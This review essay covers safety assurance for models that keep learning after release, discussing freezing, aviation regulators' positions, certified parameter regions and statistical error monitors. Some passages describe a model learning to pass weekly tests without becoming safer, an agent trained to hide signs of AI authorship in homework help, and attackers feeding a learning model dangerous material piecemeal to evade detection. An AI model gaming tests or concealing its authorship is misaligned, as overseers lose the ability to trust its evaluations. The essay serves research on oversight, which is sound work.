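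CodeBot is a thought experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how often or how quickly evidence goes out of date. It also receives feedback that a system learning only from unlabelled inputs would lack. Its refusals weaken because of users' reactions, so a model that only learned to predict its users' text would have to lose its refusals for some other reason. The growth in CodeBot's dangerous knowledge applies more readily to such a model, since reading the researchers' messages could be enough to cause it.

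Testing CodeBot every week wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. But the results would apply only to the frozen copy, and the original will have changed again by the time they are ready.

The Initiative claims that present safety methods depend completely on frozen weights, but it doesn't conclude that models should stay frozen for ever. It describes evaluating a model once and deploying it indefinitely as a temporary practice. It thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the leading models, and it wants researchers to use the time to develop limits on drift, logs of what a model has learned and triggers for re-evaluation. Someone who wants models frozen until those tools exist must also assume that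 the benefits of learning in use are worth less than the assurance that would be lost.

### Documents that expire

Developers usually publish test results in a model card, a document released with the model that describes what it can do, how it failed and what risks the developer found. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, Chan (2025) compares these cards to nutrition labels. She argues that the results come from a static model, so readers can't assume they hold for one that keeps changing. Current evaluations also cost too much to repeat continually.

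In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it each minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day. A computer might run a short automatic test on each, but people couldn't probe them all for failures by hand. In a 2026 version of the talk, Chan suggests that some checks that take less work might still be useful, such as testing that a self-driving car obeys traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. This check doesn't need a list of correct answers and remains useful if the laws change. But it would miss a car that breaks the law equally often by day and by night, and Chan doubts that such checks are enough on their own.

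### Who trains the model last

A language model first learns from a large body of text, from which its developer may have removed dangerous material. Further training then teaches it to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests, and auditors examine the result. The model gets no further training after that, so safety work has the final influence on its behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage and predicts that learning after release will eliminate it.

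The post describes learning after release as a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever job the model has. Some jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The post also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. A developer can remove such tasks from its own training environments but has much less control over the work customers assign.

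Earlier precautions also lose some of their value. If a developer filtered instructions for a dangerous procedure out of the original training text, a model that learns in use could still acquire them later. An attacker could feed it the material one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Auditing is harder too, because auditors can't easily recreate before release what a model will learn over months of real work. They could examine saved versions at regular intervals, but this would take a lot of resources, according to the paper.

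Later training can remove a model's assistant behaviour. Chan mentions that Jack Morris turned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text. He did this deliberately, so it is weak evidence of what everyday use would do. But some test-time methods use much the same training signal, predicting ordinary text.

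One possible remedy is to make safety training the last step again. Under a protocol imagined on LessWrong, a model that has learned during the day would get a small amount of character training to reinforce its intended values and manner before it returns to service. This might slow the erosion of safety training, but each day's model would still be a new version that somebody would have to test.

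The authors think it somewhat unlikely that companies will give the public agents whose updates are both opaque and unbounded, where "unbounded" means that the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. They find it plausible that companies will keep such agents mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. This would satisfy the argument for freezing for customers, but the agent inside the company would still be doing real work while its weights kept changing.

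### What aviation authorities accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the machine-learning guidance in its March 2024 concept paper to models that are frozen at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. The list of exclusions doesn't include a reason, but EASA's definition of "learning assurance" suggests one. The definition requires confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and if that process is still running, some of the errors may not have occurred yet.

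Freezing a model is necessary for approval but not sufficient. EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at the two most critical assurance levels for airborne equipment. It accepts a model that learned without labels only at level D, even if all the learning took place before approval. Level D applies to functions whose failure would have minor effects. EASA explains that some methods for showing compliance, including those for bounding how well such a model generalises, are less mature.

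These limits may change. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, since a developer can also complete that kind of training before approval. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September 2026, EASA still describes the third issue as a proposal. It also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and lists configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in service) as part of assurance.

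The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more explicit about its reasons. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, separates "learned AI", which stays as its designer left it, from "learning AI", which adapts in operation, and calls for different assurance methods for each. The FAA considers the difference critical for safety because it determines whether the designer has direct control of the algorithm. Aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs, which is harder to ask of them if the design has changed in operation.

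A second reason, quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics), is that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. The FAA doesn't rule such systems out permanently. In a passage reproduced in *Static vs. Dynamic*, an aviation blog post, the agency says they would need safety assurance during operation or as part of the learning itself, and perhaps new rules on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The blogger says the FAA expects this work to remain exploratory for more than three years.

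The blogger says that current self-driving systems are also mostly frozen after training, but cites no automotive safety standard that requires it. The aviation documents are much better evidence, but they are only evidence of what regulators know how to assure. They contain no comparison of accident rates between fixed and learning systems.

### Waiting for the next version

Freezing a model doesn't help it handle fog. In the Initiative's example, a frozen CodeBot trained in January also doesn't know about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a customer's code after the customer has corrected it a hundred times.

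One answer is to restrict where the model operates. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work, and to use it to monitor the data the component receives. If the van's domain excludes fog, the van stops using its hazard classifier when fog arrives, and the driver takes over or the delivery waits. This is safer than trusting either an old model or an untested new one, but the van makes fewer deliveries. It also doesn't help with a shift that can't be seen in the pictures, such as the ice after sunset.

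The longer-term answer is scheduled retraining. The depot collects pictures taken in fog, people label them, and the developer trains a new version and tests it on labelled pictures kept out of training. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, such a cycle can take weeks or months in aviation. For a language model, expert testing is more likely to be the expensive part. A developer could run cheap automatic tests on every version and save the experts for big changes, but would then have to show which changes are small enough to skip expert testing. That requires a known link between a change to the model and its effect on safety, which freezing was meant to make unnecessary.

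Staged release can reveal problems that the tests missed, while exposing fewer people to them. Suppose the developer gives the new version to five of the hundred vans for a week, and none has a serious failure in those 35 van-days. If each van had an 8% chance of a serious failure on any given day, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in the trial, and the full fleet would then average eight a day. So a short trial catches frequent failures but gives little evidence about rare ones.

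If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back to the previous version's parameters. This is simple with frozen releases because the old version is a known file with its own test report. But rolling back can't undo an accident, and it brings back whatever weakness led the developer to retrain. For example, a van that goes back to its old classifier must also follow its old restriction on driving in fog.

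The argument for freezing allows any number of versions, as long as someone can test each one after training and refuse to release it. Cursor's code-suggestion model, for example, doesn't learn while in use, but new versions come out daily, and those releases can include such a check. If the tests take longer than the gap between releases, the developer will have to choose between updating less often and releasing with less evidence.

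The rule is harder to defend when an update is small, urgent and provably harmless. Even if the van could re-estimate its normalisation statistics within limits its developer had shown to be safe, a strict freeze would delay that correction until the next release, and the van would have to drive through the fog with its old settings.

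## The case for allowing only changes proved safe in advance

Instead of strictly freezing the van's parameters, the developer can find a set of parameter values before release and prove that they all meet a safety requirement. The van may then learn in any way that keeps its parameters inside that set. In the earlier toy classifier, for example, each of the three numbers could move by 0.01 without the score falling below 0.98.

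Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a general method. They start by defining a safe update mechanism. An update mechanism, M, is any procedure that takes a model's parameters θ and a dataset D′ and returns a change to those parameters, whether by entropy steps, pseudo-labels or ordinary training. It is safe if

expected error of the model θ + M(θ, D′) on the original task ≤ a chosen limit, for every dataset D′.

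"Every dataset" includes one assembled by an attacker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone labelling or trusting the inputs. It also includes an empty dataset, so the source model itself has to meet the limit. Freezing a model that meets the limit trivially satisfies the guarantee, so the proposal improves on freezing only if the developer can find a set of safe parameters that allows useful changes.

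That set is the certified region, which the paper calls a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of parameter values that includes the source model, and every model in it meets the requirement. If a learning update would take the parameters outside the region, the system moves them to the nearest point inside it, a step called projection.

### Two parameters and two inputs

The simplest region is a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. For example, a model might compute the score wx + b from a single input x, for which a positive score is correct. The source model has w = 1 and b = 0, and within the box w can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1.

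For an input of 0.5, the lowest score anywhere in the box is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.30. Every model in the box classifies this input correctly, so it is certified. For an input of 0.1, the lowest score is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.02. The source model classifies this input correctly, with a score of 0.1, but a model in one corner of the box misclassifies it, so it is not certified. If these two inputs made up the whole test, the source model would have a measured accuracy of 100% and the box a certified accuracy of 50%.

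Suppose that after a foggy morning, the proposed update is w = 1.5 and b = 0.05. Projection onto a box limits each parameter separately, so it reduces w to 1.2 and leaves b unchanged. This requires no labels and almost no computation, and it works with any learning algorithm. But here it discards a harmless change, because a larger w raises the score of both inputs.

### Carrying ranges through a network

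The developer needs to know how far a network's outputs could move if every weight moved within its limits. Interval bound propagation calculates limits on this movement one layer at a time. To multiply a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 by a signal between 0.4 and 0.6, the software multiplies each pair of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest products, 0.32 and 0.72. It adds up such ranges to get a range for each signal in the next layer, repeating the process until it reaches the final scores. An answer is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

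The resulting bounds are always valid but can be much wider than necessary. Suppose an internal signal h lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network scores "hazard" as 2h and "clear" as 1.5h. "Hazard" scores higher for every possible h. But the method bounds each score separately, at 0.8 to 1.2 for "hazard" and 0.6 to 0.9 for "clear", and because these ranges overlap, it can't certify the answer. "Clear" could score higher only if h had a different value in each formula, such as 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which uses the same arithmetic to follow parameters through training, attributes this kind of error to treating each parameter as independent of the others.

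The problem is worse in deeper networks. If a signal of 1 passes through ten layers and each multiplies it by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, it can come out anywhere between 0.35 and 2.59. To keep the output within 10% of 1, the developer would have to hold each weight to within about 1%. A range of weights in the first layer also widens the range of outputs from every later layer, so boxes tend to allow some change in the last layers and almost none in the early ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network the early layers are effectively frozen. This is a problem for the van because fog changes contrast and edges, which early layers usually handle.

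### Searching for a box worth having

A box with the same area can be far more useful if it has a better shape. If w ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and b only from −0.04 to 0.04, the lowest scores for the two inputs become 0.21 and 0.01, so both are certified. Projection keeps the proposed w of 1.5 and only reduces b from 0.05 to 0.04.

For thousands of weights, finding a good box takes an automatic search. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that meets the requirement by balancing two terms:

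size of the box + λ × (error limit − worst-case error in the box).

The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting the weight λ. While the worst-case error is below the limit, λ falls and the box expands. Once the error exceeds the limit, λ rises until the second term outweighs the gain in size, and the box contracts. This is the "primal-dual" method of constrained optimisation. Because an error count jumps from one whole number to the next, the search instead uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The final certificate still uses the error count.

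The largest box often isn't the best one. In one example, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task had appeared early. Later growth widened the range allowed for weights with little effect on the output, while the weights that mattered for the new task could barely change. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each of them. When an update arrives, the method can project it onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on current data. The van could use the first rule without labels, but it would need a proxy for the loss to use the second.

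In one test, a network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more. It reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair when its weights had to stay inside an ordinary box. The best remedy used some data from the new task to decide which weights needed to change and froze the other 82.5%, which raised accuracy to 73%. Without that data, the best result was about 39%, and it varied a lot between runs. A developer who expects fog could collect such data before release, but not for a shift they haven't foreseen.

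### One certificate for every van

A certified region lets the developer bound the error of all 600 models that a van goes through in a day without testing each one or widening every margin. Suppose the developer takes 2,000 fresh labelled pictures of town roads and marks each one 1 if some model in the region might get it wrong, and 0 otherwise. If 160 pictures are marked 1, the worst-case error on the sample is 8%. Hoeffding's inequality adds the usual 2.7 points, so with 95% confidence the true error is at most 10.7% for every model in the region at once.

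This ceiling is higher than the source model's 5.7%, but it covers all 600 of the day's models and those of the other 99 vans. It does not change with the number of updates, and it would hold even for an update trained on the test pictures, because the 2,000 marks depend only on the box. One assessment before release could therefore replace a long series of later ones, which is why Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues connect their method to the predetermined changes that medical regulators have begun to accept.

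The depot could also average its vans' parameters overnight, since the average of numbers between 0.8 and 1.2 is also in that range. This works only if the vans share the same box. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), which deals with models trained on separate devices, requires a new check on every region made by combining local ones, because a combination of safe regions isn't necessarily safe.

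The calculation is valid only if the developer chooses the box before looking at the 2,000 pictures, a condition that is easy to break. A search that adjusts thousands of limits to fit those pictures can produce a box that looks safe on them partly by luck. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this, for the same reason that it doesn't cover a classifier trained on its own test set.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* doesn't clearly meet this condition. Its main text describes an evaluation set held out while the model trains, but the condition requires pictures held out from the search that sizes the box. The formulas for the search and the final certificate both average over the same sample, and the pseudocode uses one dataset both to train the model and to compute the region. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their certificates are sound for the examples used, but can't be extended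 to the wider population with the stated confidence.

The developer can easily fix this flaw by sizing the box on one labelled set and certifying it on another that the search didn't use. If the search saved ten boxes and the van might use any of them, dividing the 5% risk among ten certificates widens the margin from 2.7 to 3.6 points.

### Which layers moved in the experiments

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. In each, they trained a model on a first task, certified a region, and then trained it on further tasks with projection.

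| Benchmark | First task | Later tasks | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | Two handwritten digits | Four more pairs of digits | The whole network: two convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Split-CIFAR10 | Pictures of one animal and one vehicle | More such pairs | A small classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-18 |
| Hate speech | Jigsaw, a collection of online comments | Five other collections | One linear layer on top of a fixed language model |
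| Sentiment | Text in English | Text in other languages | One linear layer on top of a fixed language model |

The Split-MNIST experiment was repeated 100 times with different pairings of the digits. All the methods designed for continual learning did well when given the pair each digit came from. When they had to choose among all the digits seen so far, or sort them into odd and even without being given the pair, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method remained competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. Keeping old examples to recompute the region helped a great deal, and with its largest store of 15,000 examples the method outperformed a leading technique that also replays old data. In a two-task timing test, training took 43 seconds, including 13 to search for the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

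On Split-CIFAR10, measured accuracy averaged over 15 runs was also good, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the unguaranteed methods achieved. The paper plots guaranteed and measured accuracy for all four benchmarks but does not tabulate the difference. It describes the guarantees for the language tasks as conservative but non-trivial.

The last two benchmarks used text representations from several companies' language models, including OpenAI's and Voyage's. For hate speech, the requirement was a minimum balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments) on the Jigsaw comments. Updating within the region sometimes gave slightly lower accuracy on the new collection, but some combinations matched or beat the baseline. That baseline used the language model M2-BERT with a method that only discourages changes to important weights. A certified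 classifier built on a different language model may have beaten it because its text representation was better. The same caution applies to the sentiment results, where the baseline used Voyage-3, although Voyage's own model was among those that performed about as well as the baseline.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present these results as evidence that guarantees against lost alignment are possible in real language-model systems. But their experiments changed only a single layer that sorted the language models' outputs, not the models themselves. Interval bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, so a single layer is close to the easiest case. No experiment set limits on the weights of a model that writes text, so we can't tell from these results whether a chatbot that learns within such limits would keep refusing harmful requests.

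Even with a single layer, certified accuracy can be lower than the accuracy of any model in the box. Suppose one picture is misclassified only when w is near 0.8 and another only when w is near 1.2. The certificate counts two errors, although no single model makes both. Underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it, but it forces the developer to accept a weak guarantee or shrink the box.

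### InterContiNet and the price of a hard limit

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which trains a model on one task, sets a range of allowed values for each weight, and requires the ranges for each later task to fit inside the previous ones. For each task, it first trains the weights at the centre of the ranges in the ordinary way. It then starts from the widest ranges that fit and narrows them until the worst-case accuracy within them reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy.

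In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the model was 95.3% accurate on the first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task could not drop below about 90.5%, whatever it learned later. With the fraction set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. A very weak certificate is therefore not evidence that the model has forgotten anything, but it is of little use in a safety case because the model might begin to forget with further training.

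The guarantee can greatly limit how much a model learns. On one version of Split-CIFAR10, InterContiNet's accuracy averaged 72.6% across the tasks. Learning without Forgetting, which offers no guarantee, reached 93.0% by training the new model to keep giving the old model's answers. The results were closer on digits, where InterContiNet came first in one of the three settings. Wołczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that they computed their guarantees on the training set, so the guarantees might not hold on test data that differ from it.

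Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say InterContiNet accepts any valid box, while their own method searches for a large one. They found that InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, after which little further learning is possible, and point out that its published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Their version also ran faster, taking 43 seconds compared with 70 on the same two-task test.

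Re-estimating normalisation statistics, the lightest form of test-time adaptation, is hard to certify this way. InterContiNet excludes networks with batch normalisation because nobody can foresee what the running statistics will be. A developer could try setting limits on the statistics too. In the earlier example, the mean edge strength fell from 10 to 6 in fog and the standard deviation from 2 to 1. If the limits allow everything between those values, a signal of 7 can be normalised to anything from −3 to +1. The later layers would need to give the right answer over that whole range, from a very faint edge to a fairly sharp one. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest either freezing the statistics after the first task or switching to other kinds of normalisation, but freezing them would prevent the correction the van needs.

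### The old lake and the new one

The certificate covers only the original data, so it limits the van's error on the town roads where the developer collected the labelled pictures. This protects well against forgetting, so after a morning of learning from fog, the van still recognises hazards acceptably when the sun comes out. But the certificate does not limit the error in fog, so an update can stay inside the box and still make the van worse at spotting fallen branches in the conditions it is adapting to. The certificate does not limit the error on ice either, because it relies on the old labels and the correct answers have changed.

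A follow-up study of decision-making agents has the same division. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, trained agents on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They listed every square from which some move could lead into a hole and certified a box of parameters for which the agent's preferred move was safe on all of them. The agent then learned a second lake with the holes in different places. They repeated this ten times and compared three ways of learning:

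| Way of learning the new lake | Safe trips on the old lake | Average reward on the old lake | Average reward on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Projection into the certified box | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Here the guarantee held without reducing performance on the new task. It also needed no statistical margin, because the list of dangerous squares was complete. A complete list requires a world small enough to enumerate, and nobody can list every picture a camera might take. The agent also had information identifying which lake it was on, which makes it easier to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old. On larger grids, the certified agent stayed perfectly safe on the old lake but did slightly worse on the new one.

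The proof covers only the old lake, so an agent with a perfect certificate could still walk into every hole on the new one. In these experiments, the agent learned from the reward to avoid those holes. A system that learns only from unlabelled inputs gets no such reward, and neither this study nor *Provably Safe Model Updates* tested updates without labels. The guarantee would still hold for such updates, because it applies to any dataset, but it is not known whether they would bring any benefit within the limits.

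A developer has some control over what the certificate protects. The requirement could limit the rate of missed hazards instead of average accuracy, measured on hazard pictures alone so that good results on empty roads can't offset dangerous mistakes. If the developer can get labelled pictures of the mountain road, it can add a requirement for that road too. Each added requirement either shrinks the box or leaves it the same size.

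### Reusing a proof after the change

Another approach is to let the model change first and then prove the property again, starting from the old proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes an early tool of this kind, FANC, which takes bounds computed for one network and tries them on slightly altered copies. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) present a more general tool, IVAN, in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*.

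IVAN builds on verifiers that give an exact yes or no. These first try to prove the property with rough bounds. If that fails, they pick one of the units that block negative signals and treat negative and positive signals as separate cases, each of which allows tighter bounds. They keep splitting until they prove every case or find a real counterexample. The splits form a tree. To verify the updated network, IVAN starts from the old tree, after removing splits that helped little. In a small worked example, verifying the new network takes nine rounds of bounding from scratch and three with IVAN.

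Reusing the old proof gave an average speed-up of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The best single case went from 76 seconds to under 2. Most of the changes came from rounding the weights to save memory, which isn't learning. But the results show that larger changes leave less of the old proof to reuse. For one digit classifier, the speed-up was 4.4 times with light rounding and 2.0 times with heavier rounding.

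Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree is still enough to verify the new network if only the last layer changes, and by a small enough amount. Suppose the property compares a single output with a threshold, the old proof left a margin of 0.3, and the signals entering the last layer had a combined size of at most 6. The weights in that layer could then change by a combined 0.3/6 = 0.05. This is also a certified region, but it is small and covers only one layer.

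Checking each update afterwards avoids rejecting safe ones just because they fall outside the box. The update to w = 1.5 would pass at once, because both inputs still get positive scores. But the developer can't promise in advance that an update will pass, and the van has to keep its old parameters until the proof is finished. For a digit classifier with only 512 internal units, IVAN took 16 seconds to complete 83 of the easier proofs on a 64-core machine, or about 0.2 seconds each. At that speed, a van that had to prove a property for each of 2,000 pictures would need more than six minutes, but its next update arrives after one minute. The van could apply changes inside a certified box immediately and leave larger changes for the depot to check overnight.

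## The case for relying on error monitoring during use

A certified region doesn't limit the van's errors in fog, so people who favour monitoring would rather measure errors where they happen. They would let the model learn by any method, keep estimating its error rate, and stop it when the rate passes an agreed limit.

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to work out in advance which updates are safe, and it can catch failures unrelated to learning, such as a scratched lens. But some mistakes will happen before anyone reacts, so monitoring is better suited to harms that people can tolerate in small numbers than to harms that are disastrous the first time. It also requires an estimate of the error rate, which is hard to get without labels. An alarm is easiest to interpret when labels eventually arrive.

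### Betting that the error rate is too high

Many distribution shifts do no harm. An alarm triggered by every change in the pictures would take the van off the road in a light mist that its classifier handles well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether the error rate has risen above a limit. The limit is an upper bound on the source model's true error, plus a tolerance for the extra error the developer will accept. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 1,000 stored labelled pictures wrong. Hoeffding's formula puts its true error below about 10% at 95% confidence, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points makes the limit about 15%.

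The monitor compares this limit with a lower bound on the error in use, so that a few unlucky pictures don't trigger the alarm. An ordinary 95% bound works for a single calculation, but a monitor recalculates it after every batch, and each calculation is another chance of a false alarm. Ten checks on ten separate batches, each with a 5% risk, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among all the checks would keep the total risk down, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes the bounds much looser.

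A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It is a series of bounds that, with a stated probability, all hold at once, so anyone can check the monitor as often as they like. One way to build it is with a betting game. To test whether the error rate is at most 15%, a gambler starts with £1 and multiplies it by 2.7 after each error and by 0.7 after each correct answer. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the game is fair, because 0.15 × 2.7 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching £20 to one in twenty, however long the game lasts. If the true rate is 40%, the money grows quickly. Eight errors in 20 pictures would turn £1 into about £39.

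Playing the same game against every possible error rate gives a lower bound on the true rate, namely the smallest rate that the game hasn't yet ruled out. This assumes that the error rate stays constant. When it may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different formula that bounds the average error rate since monitoring began. That formula requires the inputs to be independent, and pictures taken behind the same lorry aren't independent.

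The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the running error passes the limit. If the source bound and the confidence sequence each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a digit classifier for a 10-point rise in error. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although it is the change that looks mildest to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and monitored a model that outputs a set of possible classes. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets omit the correct class too often.

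### How a good morning delays the alarm

The running error responds slowly to a failure late in the day. Suppose the van has an error rate of 6% for five hours, and then fog raises it to 40%. Even if every error were known, the average since morning would take 108 minutes to pass 15%. At 50 pictures a minute, the van would make about 2,160 errors in that time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and sounding the alarm when any test rejects. A test that started when the fog arrived does not average in the good morning before it. But with so many tests, the guarantee changes from a limit on the chance of any false alarm to a minimum average time between false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm risk of δ, that average is at least 1/δ steps. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 steps, or 20 minutes for the van. To guarantee an average of ten working days,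 δ would have to be 1 in 6,000. In the betting game, the gambler would then need to reach £6,000 instead of £20, which takes about three times as long.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a method whose expected detection delay falls as the rise in error gets larger, so small but persistent increases take the longest to find.

### Using the model's doubts in place of labels

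*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this alarm to a model that keeps changing and receives no labels. The method compares the source model's error with the average error of all the models so far, each on the batch it classified. Since it can't count errors directly, it counts the inputs on which a loss proxy exceeds a threshold. The paper's usual proxy is one minus the probability of the model's top answer, so an input classified as "hazard" with 70% probability scores 0.3.

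The threshold has to change with the model. Tent, for example, makes a model more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer pictures even if the model made as many mistakes as before. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the adapted model on the stored labelled pictures and picks the threshold that best separates its errors from its correct answers. The measure of separation is the F1 score:

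F1 = 2 × errors flagged / (2 × errors flagged + errors missed + correct answers flagged).

Suppose the source model misclassifies 60 of the 1,000 stored pictures, and a threshold flags 45 of those errors along with 50 correct answers. The threshold's F1 score is 90/(90 + 15 + 50), or about 0.58. If no other threshold scores higher, the monitor uses this one and records that it wrongly flagged 50 of the 1,000 pictures, or 5%.

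Now suppose that the proxy flags 40% of inputs in use. The lower bound on the running error, which Schirmer and colleagues call Proposition 1, is

loss threshold × (share flagged in use − share of source inputs flagged though correct).

The loss threshold separates small losses from large ones, and matters mainly for measures that give partial credit. With a threshold of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × (40% − 5%), or about 35%. The 40% and 5% both come from samples, so the monitor subtracts an allowance for sampling error, here 6 points, which leaves 29%. This is above the 15% limit, so the alarm sounds. Schirmer and colleagues show that the factor of 0.99 is unnecessary when the only possible losses are 0 and 1, and removing it makes the bound slightly tighter.

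### The same 40% with different errors behind it

The bound holds only under the paper's Assumption 1, which limits false alarms, meaning inputs that are flagged even though the model got them right. Their share of inputs, averaged over the stream so far, must be no larger than the false-alarm share on the source data plus the share of inputs in use that the model gets wrong but that are not flagged.

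This condition is needed because the monitor measures only the share of inputs flagged. The error rate equals that share, minus the share flagged but predicted correctly, plus the share predicted wrongly but not flagged. If Assumption 1 holds, the error rate can't be more than 5 percentage points below the share flagged. The table gives three invented cases, in percentages of the inputs in use, and leaves out the loss threshold and the sampling allowance.

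| Case | Flagged, wrong | Flagged, right | Not flagged, wrong | True error | Lower bound | Assumption 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog hides branches | 32 | 8 | 5 | 37 | 35 | Holds |
| Fog causes doubt but few errors | 8 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 35 | Fails |
| Ice looks like damp asphalt | 1 | 3 | 30 | 31 | −1 | Holds |

The monitor flags 40% of the pictures in each kind of fog and raises an alarm both times, but only the first alarm is justified. Nothing in the unlabelled stream distinguishes the two cases. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the stream itself.

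On ice, Assumption 1 holds easily, and the monitor raises no alarm while the model gets almost a third of the pictures wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they add to the side of the inequality that has to be larger. A developer who has somehow confirmed the assumption can trust an alarm at the stated confidence, but can't treat the absence of one as evidence of safety.

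### Old yearbooks and noisy photographs

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. Tent, SAR and SHOT adjust normalisation layers, while CoTTA updates every weight. The researchers set the limit at 5 points above the upper bound on source error, and they used streams that contained either a real failure or a change that stayed within that limit.

| Stream | Change from the source data | Error above the limit? | Monitor |
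|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | No | Silent |
| ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise at the highest severity | Yes | Alarm in under 25 batches |
| Yearbook | American school portraits from 1970–2013, after training on 1930–1969 | Yes | Alarm |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite pictures from 2015–2017, after training on 2002–2014 | No, though error rose | Silent |

The monitor gave the right result for all four methods, which is good, especially on Yearbook and FMoW-Time, where the shifts come from real changes over time. But the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 20%, and a developer who wanted 5% would have to accept longer delays. Schirmer and colleagues also shuffled the test pictures, which makes the independence condition more likely to hold than it would be for a camera on a moving van.

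In another test, the noise gradually increased. With Tent, the error still passed the limit, but later. The alarm that used no labels went off only slightly later than one that used the true labels. An alarm that simply treated the model's uncertainty as its error rate did much worse. It missed the failure in all but one case in this test and every failure on Yearbook, and it raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

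To test whether a monitor that relies on the model's own confidence still works when the model collapses, Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very large step size until it assigned every picture to the same class. The alarm sounded soon afterwards, probably because of the stored labels. A collapsed model gets almost all the stored pictures wrong too, so the threshold with the best F1 score flags nearly everything. Labels from the old conditions can therefore reveal a model that has broken everywhere, but not one that is wrong only on ice.

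The monitor failed with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. Those methods rescale the layer, which makes the model's uncertainty almost the same for every input, so the proxy couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones and the alarm missed severe shifts. Using the distance between an input's internal representation and the nearest class prototype (a typical example of a class) as the proxy instead gave much tighter bounds. The developer would have to know before release that this switch is needed, which means testing proxies on labelled examples of shifted data.

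Assumption 1 also failed slightly at the start of some streams, and it failed throughout for the unadapted source model under the heaviest noise. That model kept its original threshold, which fit noisy images poorly. Freezing the model therefore doesn't make this kind of monitoring more reliable.

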